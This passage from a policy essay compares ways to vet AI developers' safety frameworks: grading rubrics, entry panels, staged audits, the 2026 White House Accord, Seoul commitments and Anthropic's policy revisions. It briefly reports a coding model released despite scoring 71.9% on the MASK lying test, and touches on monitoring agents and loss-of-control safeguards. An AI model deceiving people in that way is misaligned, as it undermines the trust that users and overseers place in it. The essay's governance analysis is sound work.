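| F | Not at all; almost everything needs work | Far from commensurate |

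By these definitions, a panel that admits developers with a C admits some whose effort falls short of the stakes, so the natural pass mark is a B. But *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* expects graders to have the most trouble telling the middle grades apart. This is a problem for a panel that must distinguish a B from a C to decide whom to admit.

The rubric offers three ways to grade. In a survey, independent experts, preferably more than 20, grade each criterion and may explain why, and the organisers report the averages. This is the cheapest option, but a rigid questionnaire may miss context. A Delphi study starts the same way, but the experts then see everyone's anonymised reasons, discuss them in a workshop and can revise their grades. It takes longer, people drop out, and some may defer to the most eminent participant. In an audit, graders get confidential documents, interviews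 with staff and perhaps a chance to watch safety tests. This is the best way to judge adherence, but it costs the most and depends on the developer's cooperation.

Alaga and colleagues admit several other weaknesses. Many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively, few people have the expertise to apply them, and the list is probably incomplete. A developer can learn from a poor grade what to improve, but not how. The rubric also treats all seven criteria as equally important, although a framework with an F on credibility and robustness would deserve no praise for top grades on the other criteria.

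For this reason they advise against a single overall grade. In a footnote, they suggest multiplying the three category scores, each with its own weight, for anyone who still wants one. Multiplication penalizes uneven scores. Scores of 9, 9 and 2 add up to 20, as do 7, 7 and 6, but the products are 162 and 294. The weights don't affect the ranking, however, because they combine into one constant that multiplies every framework's score. A panel that wanted effectiveness to count for more would have to use the weights as exponents.

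Alaga and colleagues did not grade any real frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), working at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Their 65 weighted criteria come mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and are much more specific than those in Alaga and colleagues' rubric. One is whether the developer states the maximum risk it will accept in each area, such as a number of deaths for biological weapons or an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks.

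Each score runs from 0% to 100% in seven steps, and firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it for consistency. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the researchers published a quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. These suggestions address the complaint that grades don't tell developers how to improve.

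### How an entry panel could work

Someone other than the applicants should write the criteria. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, points to American accounting, where a nonprofit board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. For AI, the criteria could require every framework to have thresholds, a condition for halting and a named person in charge, but let the developer choose and justify the exact thresholds. Cihon and colleagues similarly recommend relying on lasting governance criteria and adjusting technical ones as AI changes.

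The developer would then submit its framework, any confidential annexes, and evidence that it has the staff and money to carry out the framework. The panel should also collect its own evidence, for instance by interviewing the people named in the framework, since applicants can otherwise mislead it by choosing what to send. It would have to decide in advance what it will assess, because that choice can affect the result. Stelling and colleagues rank Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while the website AI Lab Watch puts Google DeepMind well ahead, largely because Stelling and colleagues score only the frameworks.

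Members would grade separately before discussing, as in a Delphi study. Anyone who had helped an applicant would have to sit out that applicant's review, which could happen fairly often in a field this small. SaferAI, for example, contributed to G42's framework and later scored it.

A pass mark that sets a minimum on each criterion is better than one based on an average, because good transparency can't make up for safeguards that wouldn't work. It is harder to decide how high to set the pass mark. The best framework in SaferAI's assessment scored 34%, so a panel using that scale with a pass mark of 50% would have admitted nobody. SaferAI calls its benchmark aspirational, and a panel could reasonably start lower and announce dates for raising the pass mark. It would have to avoid lowering the pass mark until everyone passes, because it would then be as lenient as the panel in the invented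 example.

A developer should see a draft of the decision and be able to correct factual errors. Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to follow the same procedure and to protect their conclusions from undue influence. If the developer still disagreed, panel members who hadn't graded it could hear an appeal. Keeping the first round confidential would make applying less risky, but the panel should still publish its final refusals.

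The panel also needs rules for repeat reviews. Suppose rejected developers in the invented example can resubmit the same document without limit, and the panel's mistakes are independent each time. After three attempts, about 49% of inadequate frameworks would have passed, and the adequate share of the list would have dropped from 75% to 58%. The panel should therefore accept a new application only if the developer has changed the framework to address the reasons for refusal. A pass should lapse after a substantial revision of the framework, and otherwise after a year.

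### Objections

An entry check has an obvious weakness, because a good document proves little about conduct. The best frameworks are public, so a careless developer could copy their wording and pass. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a document-based score can overrate a company that makes detailed promises but follows through poorly, and underrate one that does more than it writes down. The adherence criteria help a little, because a developer can't copy another company's staff or budget. Precise wording also makes later violations easier to prove, which matters under California's law, where a developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaching its own framework. But neither of these turns an entry check into a compliance review. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports that more successful programmes often use third parties to check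 compliance, which supports ongoing checks more than a check at sign-up.

People may also read a pass as a guarantee. Edelman notes that web users seemed to take privacy seals as a sign of good business practices, although the rules behind the seals were much narrower. A safety label would encourage the same mistake. Even with the strict panel in the invented example, one in four listed signatories has an inadequate framework, and an incident at one of those companies could embarrass the panel too.

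The panel could publish the grades, the version reviewed and the pass's expiry date. It could also adopt the assurance levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues, which show how much an assessor relied on the company's own information. Specialists would use these details, but most customers would probably see only the label. Still, people can read too much into an unchecked signature just as easily, and they have less reason to trust it.

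The remaining worry is that developers who know the criteria can write their commitments just to satisfy them. Gallagher argues that Anthropic designed the separate framework it published for California's law to be easy to comply with, so an auditor who checked compliance would find little wrong. This favours reviewing whether a framework is adequate, but that review can become a formality too. SaferAI's criteria mostly record whether a commitment is present, so a developer could score well for having thresholds even if they were too high to catch a dangerous model.

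A checklist can also penalise a better framework. Alaga and colleagues mention a possible framework under which a developer trains no frontier model until it can formally verify safety. Such a framework might contain few of the usual tests and safeguards, yet be safer than one that has them all. It could still do well on their credibility criterion, which is about whether the reasoning is sound rather than whether the standard parts are present. But graders' judgements are less consistent than checklist results, and harder to defend to a developer that has been refused. A panel could use a checklist to turn away frameworks that lack the basics, then judge the rest and publish its reasons.

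## The case for signing first and reviewing by a fixed date

Staged review lets any developer sign on the first day and has an outsider judge that developer by a fixed date. Signing first is meant to include careless developers that a strict entry panel would leave without any commitment. The later review is meant to let outsiders tell careless developers from careful ones, which they can't do when self-assessment goes unchecked.

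The review may also improve conduct before it takes place. Homewood and colleagues cite research finding that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and that some tell auditors about problems they had kept from senior management. That research comes from other kinds of organisation, and the effect presumably depends on employees believing the audit will happen.

### Why the terms have to be fixed at signing

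Suppose a developer has just signed with an inadequate framework. Repairing the framework would take staff time and might delay a launch, so the developer will do it only if the repair is worth more than it costs. Let *L* be the value of the label to the developer and *r* the chance that the review takes place. Let *g* be the amount by which a repair raises the developer's chance of passing, and *e* the chance that a developer that fails loses the label. The repair is then worth:

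*r* × *g* × *e* × *L*

In the invented example, the strict panel passed 90% of adequate frameworks and 20% of inadequate ones, so *g* is 0.7. If the review and the loss of the label are both certain, a repair is worth 70% of the label's value. With the lenient panel, which passed 90% of adequate frameworks and 70% of inadequate ones, a repair is worth only 20%. With the strict panel, but a 50% chance of review and a 50% chance of losing the label, it is worth 17.5%.

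Because the terms multiply, a low value for any one can remove most of the incentive. A firm date keeps *r* high, and a known consequence keeps *e* high. Clear criteria keep *g* high, since a developer can't revise its framework to meet an unwritten standard.

Organisers have the most bargaining power before anyone signs. After signing, a developer will usually prefer a later date, vaguer criteria and a milder penalty, and the other signatories will often agree. A developer that failed under criteria written after it signed could also complain, with some justification, that it never accepted them.

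Since the science is still young, the organisers shouldn't try to settle every technical detail on the first day. They can fix the basic requirements, name whoever will decide the rest, and set a deadline for those decisions well before the review.

### Designing the review

Homewood and colleagues wrote their proposal for a company that commissions a review of itself, not for the signatories of a shared commitment. A staged commitment would still have to answer the same six questions, and Homewood and colleagues suggest three sets of answers.

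| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and domain experts |
| What evidence? | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | Structural, procedural, operational and technical |
| How does the reviewer judge compliance? | Against the framework's own wording | Against a light set of controls | Against a comprehensive set of controls |
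| What does the company disclose? | Publicly, that a review took place | Publicly, the overall result; privately, a summary for key stakeholders | Publicly, a summary; privately, detailed results for key stakeholders |
| What happens after a bad finding? | No delay to anything | Delay to certain actions until compliant in a few key areas | Delay to certain actions until compliant in key areas |
| When? | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

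Under the minimalist package, an accounting firm would read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and organisation chart. The firm could confirm that a Safety Advisory Group exists, but not that the group had approved anything. It would also have to decide what "sufficiently minimize" means. If the firm found a breach, OpenAI would not have to delay any launch, and the public would learn only that a review had happened.

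A commitment that required only "an independent compliance review" would let every signatory choose this version. The middle package is about the least that would make the label informative. Its reviewer could read internal reports, interview staff and check whether an approval came before a launch. The company would publish the overall result.

The table makes the choice of reviewer look more obvious than it is. Homewood and colleagues also consider consulting firms, specialist AI auditors and security auditors. An accounting firm knows how to run an audit but may not know whether a test for dangerous biological knowledge is good, which is a reason to pair it with an evaluation firm.

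Even the comprehensive package lets a developer go ahead while it is out of compliance in some areas. That seems sensible, because a missing training record shouldn't hold up a launch. But the commitment would have to name the key areas in advance, or a developer could decide after a breach that the area was minor. For OpenAI, the obvious candidates are the safeguards and security controls it promises for High-capability models.

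A fixed annual review can also be badly timed. A developer can release several models in twelve months, and a reviewer who arrives before any major launch will have little conduct to examine. Homewood and colleagues list event-based reviews as an option but leave them out of all three packages. A staged commitment could combine a fixed date with an event-based review by requiring the first review within a year of signing or within three months of the first major launch, whichever comes first.

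Reviews have drawbacks that organisers should plan for. Some of the expense is fixed regardless of the review's scope, so a small developer may not be able to afford it. Employees may censor themselves in front of a reviewer. A reviewer can also leak secrets or store them badly. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, though that figure covers all third parties, not just reviewers. Companies can reduce the risk by logging which files reviewers open, splitting the work so that no reviewer sees everything, and keeping the most sensitive documents in a reading room.

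### How much confidence a review can justify

Two reviews finished by the same deadline can justify very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence a review justifies.

| Level | How the auditor works | What an outsider can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides | A particular system has the properties the auditor checked, if the company's information was accurate | The peak of current practice; recommended as the baseline for frontier AI |
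| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements | Something about how the company as a whole manages risk, though it could still have deceived the auditor | Recommended near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted across the company's systems and processes | More about the company as a whole, but still not that it was honest | Not yet feasible |
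| AAL-4 | Examines enough to detect serious deception | The company did not deceive the auditor about anything material | Not yet feasible |

Even a fully cooperative developer cannot currently commission an audit that rules out deception. Many of the paper's contributors work at organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They have an interest in making auditing look useful, so they are more credible when they say that half of their own scale is not yet achievable.

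The levels suit a staged commitment because the requirement can rise over time. Signatories could commit to AAL-1 for the first review and AAL-2 for the next, and the published list could show which level each had reached. Without a stated level, a company that gave an auditor a few documents could claim the same "independent audit" as one that gave an auditor access to its internal systems.

Brundage and colleagues also want audits to cover internal use of models, security and how the company makes safety decisions. They warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems. Each finding should therefore state the assumptions it depends on and lapse when they stop being true. An annual review can cover matters that change slowly, such as governance, while a new release or a serious incident should trigger another review.

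### The White House Accord

The Accord of September 2026 is the main current example of a commitment that companies signed first and agreed to have outsiders check later. It is one page long and sets out four layers of controls and audits, most of which The Western Journal quotes.

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as the developer intends) during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biological security and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
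2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal and external reviewers, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The first layer deals directly with what a model might do. The other three check only whether the controls work as intended, so they could all function perfectly and still miss controls that are too weak by design.

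When the companies signed, they had set no date for the audit and had no criteria for it, only an agreement to meet and "establish standards and best practices". The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the document imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of supervision. The document also doesn't specify what the board committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem. In the formula above, *r*, *g* and *e* were all unknown.

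The Accord left the hard terms for later, which should at least have made it easy to join. Yet Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting and did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft had signed in Seoul, so it has been willing to make such promises. Several others who attended without signing run companies that mainly make chips or other software, so their absence means less. One abstention is weak evidence, but it adds to the doubt about whether easy terms secure participation.

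About nine weeks later, on 3 December 2026, the administration's AI task force met the six signatories, and the White House announced dates for the following milestones (CNA, 2026).

| Milestone | Date | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Agreed |
| Announce a process for implementing internal controls | 31 December 2026 | Agreed |
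| Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | 31 January 2027 | Committed |
| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance with the Accord | 31 January 2027 | "Will aim" |

*Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Semafor as saying that the meeting "adds heft" to what is still a nonbinding agreement. That seems fair, because from 1 January a journalist can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and a company without one will have missed a date it accepted.

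The dates might have some legal force. The chairman of the FTC and the director of national intelligence head the task force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). If a company hired no auditor by the deadline, the FTC would find the breach unusually simple to prove. However, an official who helped negotiate the deadlines may not want to publicize that a company missed one.

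The milestones announced so far under the Accord set a deadline for appointing an auditor but omit the most important date, when the auditor has to report. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive its first report in 2029 and still have met every deadline. The task force could add a reporting deadline at a later meeting, but it may not have long to do so. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force started work in mid-October, so its 120 days would run out in about mid-February. If its attention ends then, it will have only a couple of weeks after the last milestone to press for more.

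### Hiring the auditor before the standards are due

The companies are to hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards in place. There are good reasons to start this early, even though an auditor normally compares what a company does with a standard.

Negotiating access can take weeks, as it apparently did at OpenAI, so a company that began in February might have no working auditor until spring. An auditor can also warn a company that a draft standard is impossible to check, such as a rule that staff must "closely monitor" a model's agents. An auditor could test a more specific rule, which might require software to record every command an agent runs and an employee to examine each flagged command within a day.

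Some work doesn't depend on the new standards. A company with a safety framework has already written down much of what it intends its controls to do. In January, an auditor could compare OpenAI's conduct with its Preparedness Framework and record a baseline.

The main danger is that the company and the auditor will sign a contract setting scope, access and perhaps a fee before either knows what the standards require. If the contract covers only released models, and the January standards turn out to cover agents that the company uses internally, the auditor would need the company's consent to look at the agents, and the company could refuse or delay. A company can also choose an auditor whose methods it already knows, then argue for standards that are easy to satisfy under those methods.

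An auditor that helps write the standards would later be judging its own work, which can compromise its independence. The Accord has no rules on auditor independence, since it doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor.

The phrase "minimum internal standards" is also ambiguous. It could mean a common minimum that all six companies apply internally, or a minimum that each company sets for itself. With a common minimum, outsiders could eventually compare the six audits. If each company sets its own, an auditor can only report whether the company met that standard, and a more lenient standard would be easier to meet. The order of the two deadlines would then hardly matter.

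Contract terms can solve most of these problems. The contract could require an audit against whatever standards are in force at the time, let the auditor widen the scope, and prevent the company from dismissing the auditor for doing so. The companies could also promise a baseline report early in 2027 and a full one by a stated date later that year.

The board meetings are harder to defend, because a committee that meets by 31 January will have at most a few weeks of work from a newly hired auditor. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports suggest that a careful assessment can take months, so the directors will probably have to judge compliance largely from what management tells them. A second meeting after the first audit report would be more useful.

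Some signatories may already have met the December deadline for an auditor. OpenAI has agreements with four assessors, and Anthropic has an arrangement with METR. These seem to qualify because the Accord allows for an "auditor or evaluator", but the December announcement mentions only an auditor. If they count, the deadline mostly affects the other four companies.

### Europe and Illinois

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is one example of a staged commitment backed by a regulator. A company signs, then submits its framework to the European Commission's AI Office. The Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026, the year after the Code appeared, so early signers could call themselves signatories for a time without facing fines.

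The EU settled much more at the start than the White House did. Companies could read the Code before they signed it. They knew which body would check them and when it could begin to fine them, and they had no say in choosing that body. A company also gains little by leaving the Code when it expects a bad finding, because the AI Act still applies to it and it would have to show compliance some other way.

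The AI Office could start enforcing the rules in August 2026, but it didn't have to judge every signatory by then. If a company hasn't been fined, outsiders can't tell whether the AI Office found its framework satisfactory or hasn't examined it yet. The Accord similarly sets a date for appointing a reviewer but not for the review itself, though the EU's reviewer is much more powerful. A published schedule of reviews could improve either arrangement.

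Illinois Senate Bill 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Because this duty comes from legislation, a developer can't avoid it by declining to sign a voluntary commitment.

Waiting until 2028 for the first Illinois audit gives audit organisations time to recruit, as they have too few staff to examine every developer now. The Accord, by contrast, gave companies only four weeks from the announcement to hire an auditor. The drawback of waiting is that developers will probably release several generations of models before the first Illinois audit, and at least some of those should be examined. The Accord could give auditors practice in the meantime. An auditor hired in December 2026 would have at least a year to learn which access it needs and which standards it can test before the annual audits begin.

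### When dates slip and nobody gets expelled

Critics of staged review can reasonably object that the second stage may never happen. After the signing, the developer may be busy, the reviewer short of staff and the government occupied with other matters. The Accord's companies say only that they "will aim" to hold their board meetings on time, so a company that misses the date hasn't broken a promise.

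A developer that remains a signatory until someone removes it benefits from every delay in the review. Organisers can give it a reason to hand over documents promptly by making its status lapse unless a reviewer reports by the fixed date. A lapse would be unfair to a developer whose reviewer was late, so the rules could allow one short extension when the reviewer confirms that the developer supplied everything on time.

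Stopping signatories from shaping the criteria is harder. Under the Accord, the companies that auditors will assess are meeting to write the standards. They know their systems better than anyone, and standards written without them might be unworkable. But each company has an interest in a standard it already meets, and because the six work by consensus, the most reluctant one can delay the rest.

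The signing text could include a fallback under which auditors use criteria from an outside source, such as the rubric by Alaga and colleagues, if the companies haven't agreed on standards by a certain date. Companies that stalled would then lose their influence over the standards. Brundage and colleagues go further and want a nonprofit body to oversee the auditors, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They would also let auditors define their own criteria instead of only confirming tests that the company selected. The National Law Review suggests that regulators could eventually set minimum standards for auditors' independence and methods, which would build on the Accord's statement that it "may make sense to codify these steps".

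The objection about expulsion is the most serious, because the people who run a commitment usually don't want to lose members, as TRUSTe's few revocations suggest. Removing one of the Accord's six signatories would mean a public quarrel between the White House and a leading AI company over a document the president signed.

In the invented example, all 20 developers sign, 8 of them with adequate frameworks, and the strict panel reviews everyone a year later. Nobody repairs anything in the meantime, so the other 12 frameworks are still inadequate at the review.

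| Chance that a developer that fails loses the label | Signatories after the review | Share adequate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.6 | 75% |
| 50% | 14.8 | 51% |
| 10% | 19.0 | 42% |
| 0% | 20 | 40% |

If the organisers always remove developers that fail, staged review ends with the same list as a strict entry panel. If they remove only one in ten of those that fail, the list is barely better than under self-assessment, even though the reviewers did the same work.

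Publishing the verdicts would recover most of what the organisers lose by being lenient. In this example, 75% of the developers that pass have adequate frameworks, compared with about 8% of those that fail. With the verdicts published, outsiders can tell the two groups apart even if all 20 developers stay on the list. Since many customers will look only at the list, the verdicts should appear there, with each developer marked as awaiting review, passed, failed or overdue. An organiser who would never expel a large company might still be willing to record that it failed, especially if the rules leave no choice.

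A developer that expects to fail could still withdraw shortly before the review. Nobody can stop it under a purely voluntary commitment, but its name can stay on the list with the date it left. Developers that expect to pass have little reason to leave then, so outsiders would be right to treat a late withdrawal almost as a failure.

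## What AI companies did after signing without a check

Enough time has passed since the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024 to test whether companies that sign without an outside check write adequate frameworks and keep their promises.

What the companies did after signing can't show whether a review before sign-up would have worked better, because no comparison group had to pass one. If the frameworks the companies wrote are weak, a review panel might have strengthened them, or it might have left the same companies with no framework.

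### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that the 16 signatories had done what they promised. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators that use the original wording, such as whether the company uses outside red-teamers and whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company scored 1 if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator, and 0 otherwise.

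Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording caused many of the disagreements. For instance, it is unclear what a company must do to count as "advancing privacy".

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%, and Apple did worst with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, while the eight that joined in September averaged 44.6%.

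Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the first group's two-month head start can't explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. Inflection's score supports this. It signed in July along with six members of the Frontier Model Forum but scored 37%, while those six averaged 74%. One company is weak evidence, but signing early doesn't seem to explain the higher scores.

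Companies did worst on protecting unreleased model weights. Eleven of the 16 met none of the three indicators, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two each. The paper gives the average score as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results section, but only 17% fits the individual scores it reports.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company protected its weights, though it may still have done so. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences to potential thieves. Some signatories largely don't develop models, so they may have had few weights to protect. Still, at least one company met each of the three indicators, which suggests that the others could have disclosed a little more without much risk.

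When a promised measure only works if it is public, a lack of public evidence is a stronger sign that the company didn't carry it out. Eight companies scored zero on rewards for people who report flaws, and such rewards won't attract many reports unless people know about them. Missing documents on public reporting come closest to a breach, since the company promised to publish them. Even OpenAI got no credit for reporting the limitations of its flagship model or the uses it was suited to. The researchers may have missed some documents, because companies often bury them deep in their websites or take them down.

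The scores can also be too generous. All 16 companies got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, whether or not they shared anything there. The average score for labelling AI-generated images and audio was 92%, partly because companies that don't make models that generate images or audio met the terms automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%. The search for evidence also went back to the start of 2023, before any company had signed, so companies could earn points for things they were already doing.

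So 53% is not a compliance rate, but researchers who reviewed hundreds of documents could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised. This weakens Wildeford's argument that reputation will restrain companies. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after signing, signatories publish what they did about each commitment. That would be a modest version of staged review, with a fixed date but no outside reviewer.

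### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. The deadline for publishing one was 10 February 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

Around that date, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included frameworks from 11 of the 20 companies that had signed by then or joined later. One of the 11, from Elon Musk's xAI, was only a draft. METR found that Nvidia had become the twelfth company by March. xAI replaced its draft in August, six months late. METR still counted twelve companies in December 2025.

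Six of the remaining eight companies had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counted neither company among the twelve.

Missing the deadline had no formal consequence, since the Seoul text contains no penalty. Ten months later, METR still listed the six as companies that had agreed to the commitments. They did get some bad publicity. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported nine days after the deadline that most of the original 16 signatories had not fully kept their promise. It named Meta and xAI even though they had published frameworks, as well as Mistral, which had not published one and still hadn't by December.

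Letting companies sign without a check still produced many frameworks. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered only those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. By March 2025 METR had nine more to compare. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed, had not published frameworks when Stelling and colleagues did their assessment. The appearance of so many new frameworks around one deadline suggests that the promise had some effect, although companies that sign may already be more willing to publish. This is probably the best evidence in the record for letting companies sign before anyone reviews them, and it also supports giving them a fixed date.

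### How good the frameworks are

Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve frameworks, which scored from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%. Some of the shortfall may be because the field is newer than the industries the criteria came from.

Stelling and colleagues estimated how a company would score if it adopted the highest-scoring existing commitment on each of the 65 criteria. The result was 54%, three times the median.

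| Part of the framework | Median score | Best existing commitments combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards against misuse, theft and loss of control | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: which risks the company looks for | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation: how much risk is acceptable, and how to measure it | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance, where companies could adopt practices from banking, aviation and nuclear power. G42 scored 90% on external audit, but seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. A panel could have asked for an internal auditor or a board risk committee in 2024, since neither required advances in AI testing.

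It would have had more trouble with risk analysis, because no company does it well enough to copy. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could verify. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

The frameworks are also vague about when a company would pause development. Most use phrases such as "may consider" and leave the final decision to executives. This makes it hard to predict what a company will do, or to show afterwards that it broke its commitment.

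The more recent *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. But it said these frameworks "have weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. The timing suggests that the improvement was due partly to legislation, not to voluntary promises alone.

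Both of these assessors want stricter rules, but the typical framework also falls far short of commitments that other companies have already made. This gives little support to the claim that signing without a check leads to adequate frameworks.

### Weaker wording and disputed launches

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, and both weakened some commitments. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. In the August version, it said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. xAI also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. A month earlier, it had released its Grok 4 model, which exceeded those thresholds on hacking tests.

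Google DeepMind's second framework used a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of its threshold for automated AI research. The third referred only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". It also let the company justify deploying a model partly by how little risk the model added compared with competitors' models, and it no longer named the three internal councils that oversaw the framework.

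Neither company clearly explained these changes. Stelling and colleagues point out that this makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has lowered its standards or only simplified its public text.

Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, describes three launches in which companies interpreted their own rules generously:

- xAI's August framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. It said the threshold didn't apply because the model was for coding.
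- OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. Gallagher argues that this should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said these safeguards were only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test.
- Google's framework requires new evaluations after a material increase in performance. In February 2026 an update to its Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said the older model's evaluations still applied, then said it had carried out additional ones.

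The Midas Project is a campaign group, and the companies have answers to its accusations. But in each dispute, the developer had the final say on what its own rule meant.

An adequacy review could have prevented some of these problems. If a reviewer had asked xAI whether its threshold covered coding models, xAI would have had to write the exemption into the framework or give it up. A reviewer could also have prompted OpenAI to clarify when its misalignment safeguards applied. But only a later compliance review could resolve the Google case, because it depends on which tests the company ran before a particular launch.

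### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy scored highest in the twelve-company assessment and has the best-documented history. Its first version, from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. If models advanced faster than the safeguards, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

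| Version | Date | Some of the main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Introduces safety levels and the commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Extends the interval between full assessments from three months to six; replaces pre-specified tests with a reasoned case that a model is far enough from a threshold |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds thresholds for weapons and AI research; drops the promise to define tests for the next safety level before reaching it |
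| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the general commitment to pause; adds a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and some external review |
| 3.1 to 3.3 | April to May 2026 | Clarifies that Anthropic may still pause; gives its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, power to request external reviews; revises a weapons threshold |

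METR's *Published company policies* also lists a version 3.4, which makes nine versions in about three years, so even a yearly review would miss some.

Some of the early changes followed Anthropic's own compliance checks. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting these lapses, since nobody had forced it to. But it also judged for itself that they posed minimal risk, and then relaxed the rule in the new version of its policy, allowing six months between evaluations instead of three.

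Anthropic made the change to ASL-3 security in the same month that it first put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect. It said that theft by insiders mattered little to the threats this level addressed. The policy didn't require Anthropic to consult an outside reviewer, though one might well have agreed.

Version 3.0 went much further. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. Previously, Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did, although version 2.2 said it might lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, such as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

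In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close. Anthropic will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make the same argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

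Anthropic has made no promise to delay if even one careless competitor is close behind. It says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. The older commitment would have mattered most then, because companies are most tempted to cut corners when they face competition.

Version 3.0 may no longer fit Anthropic's Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model in the extreme case, and nobody is responsible for deciding whether it does.

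### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) argues that if one developer stopped while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also thinks some of the safeguards for more capable models may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. According to a RAND report it cites, security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic had hoped governments would step in by the time models became this capable, but governments moved slowly.

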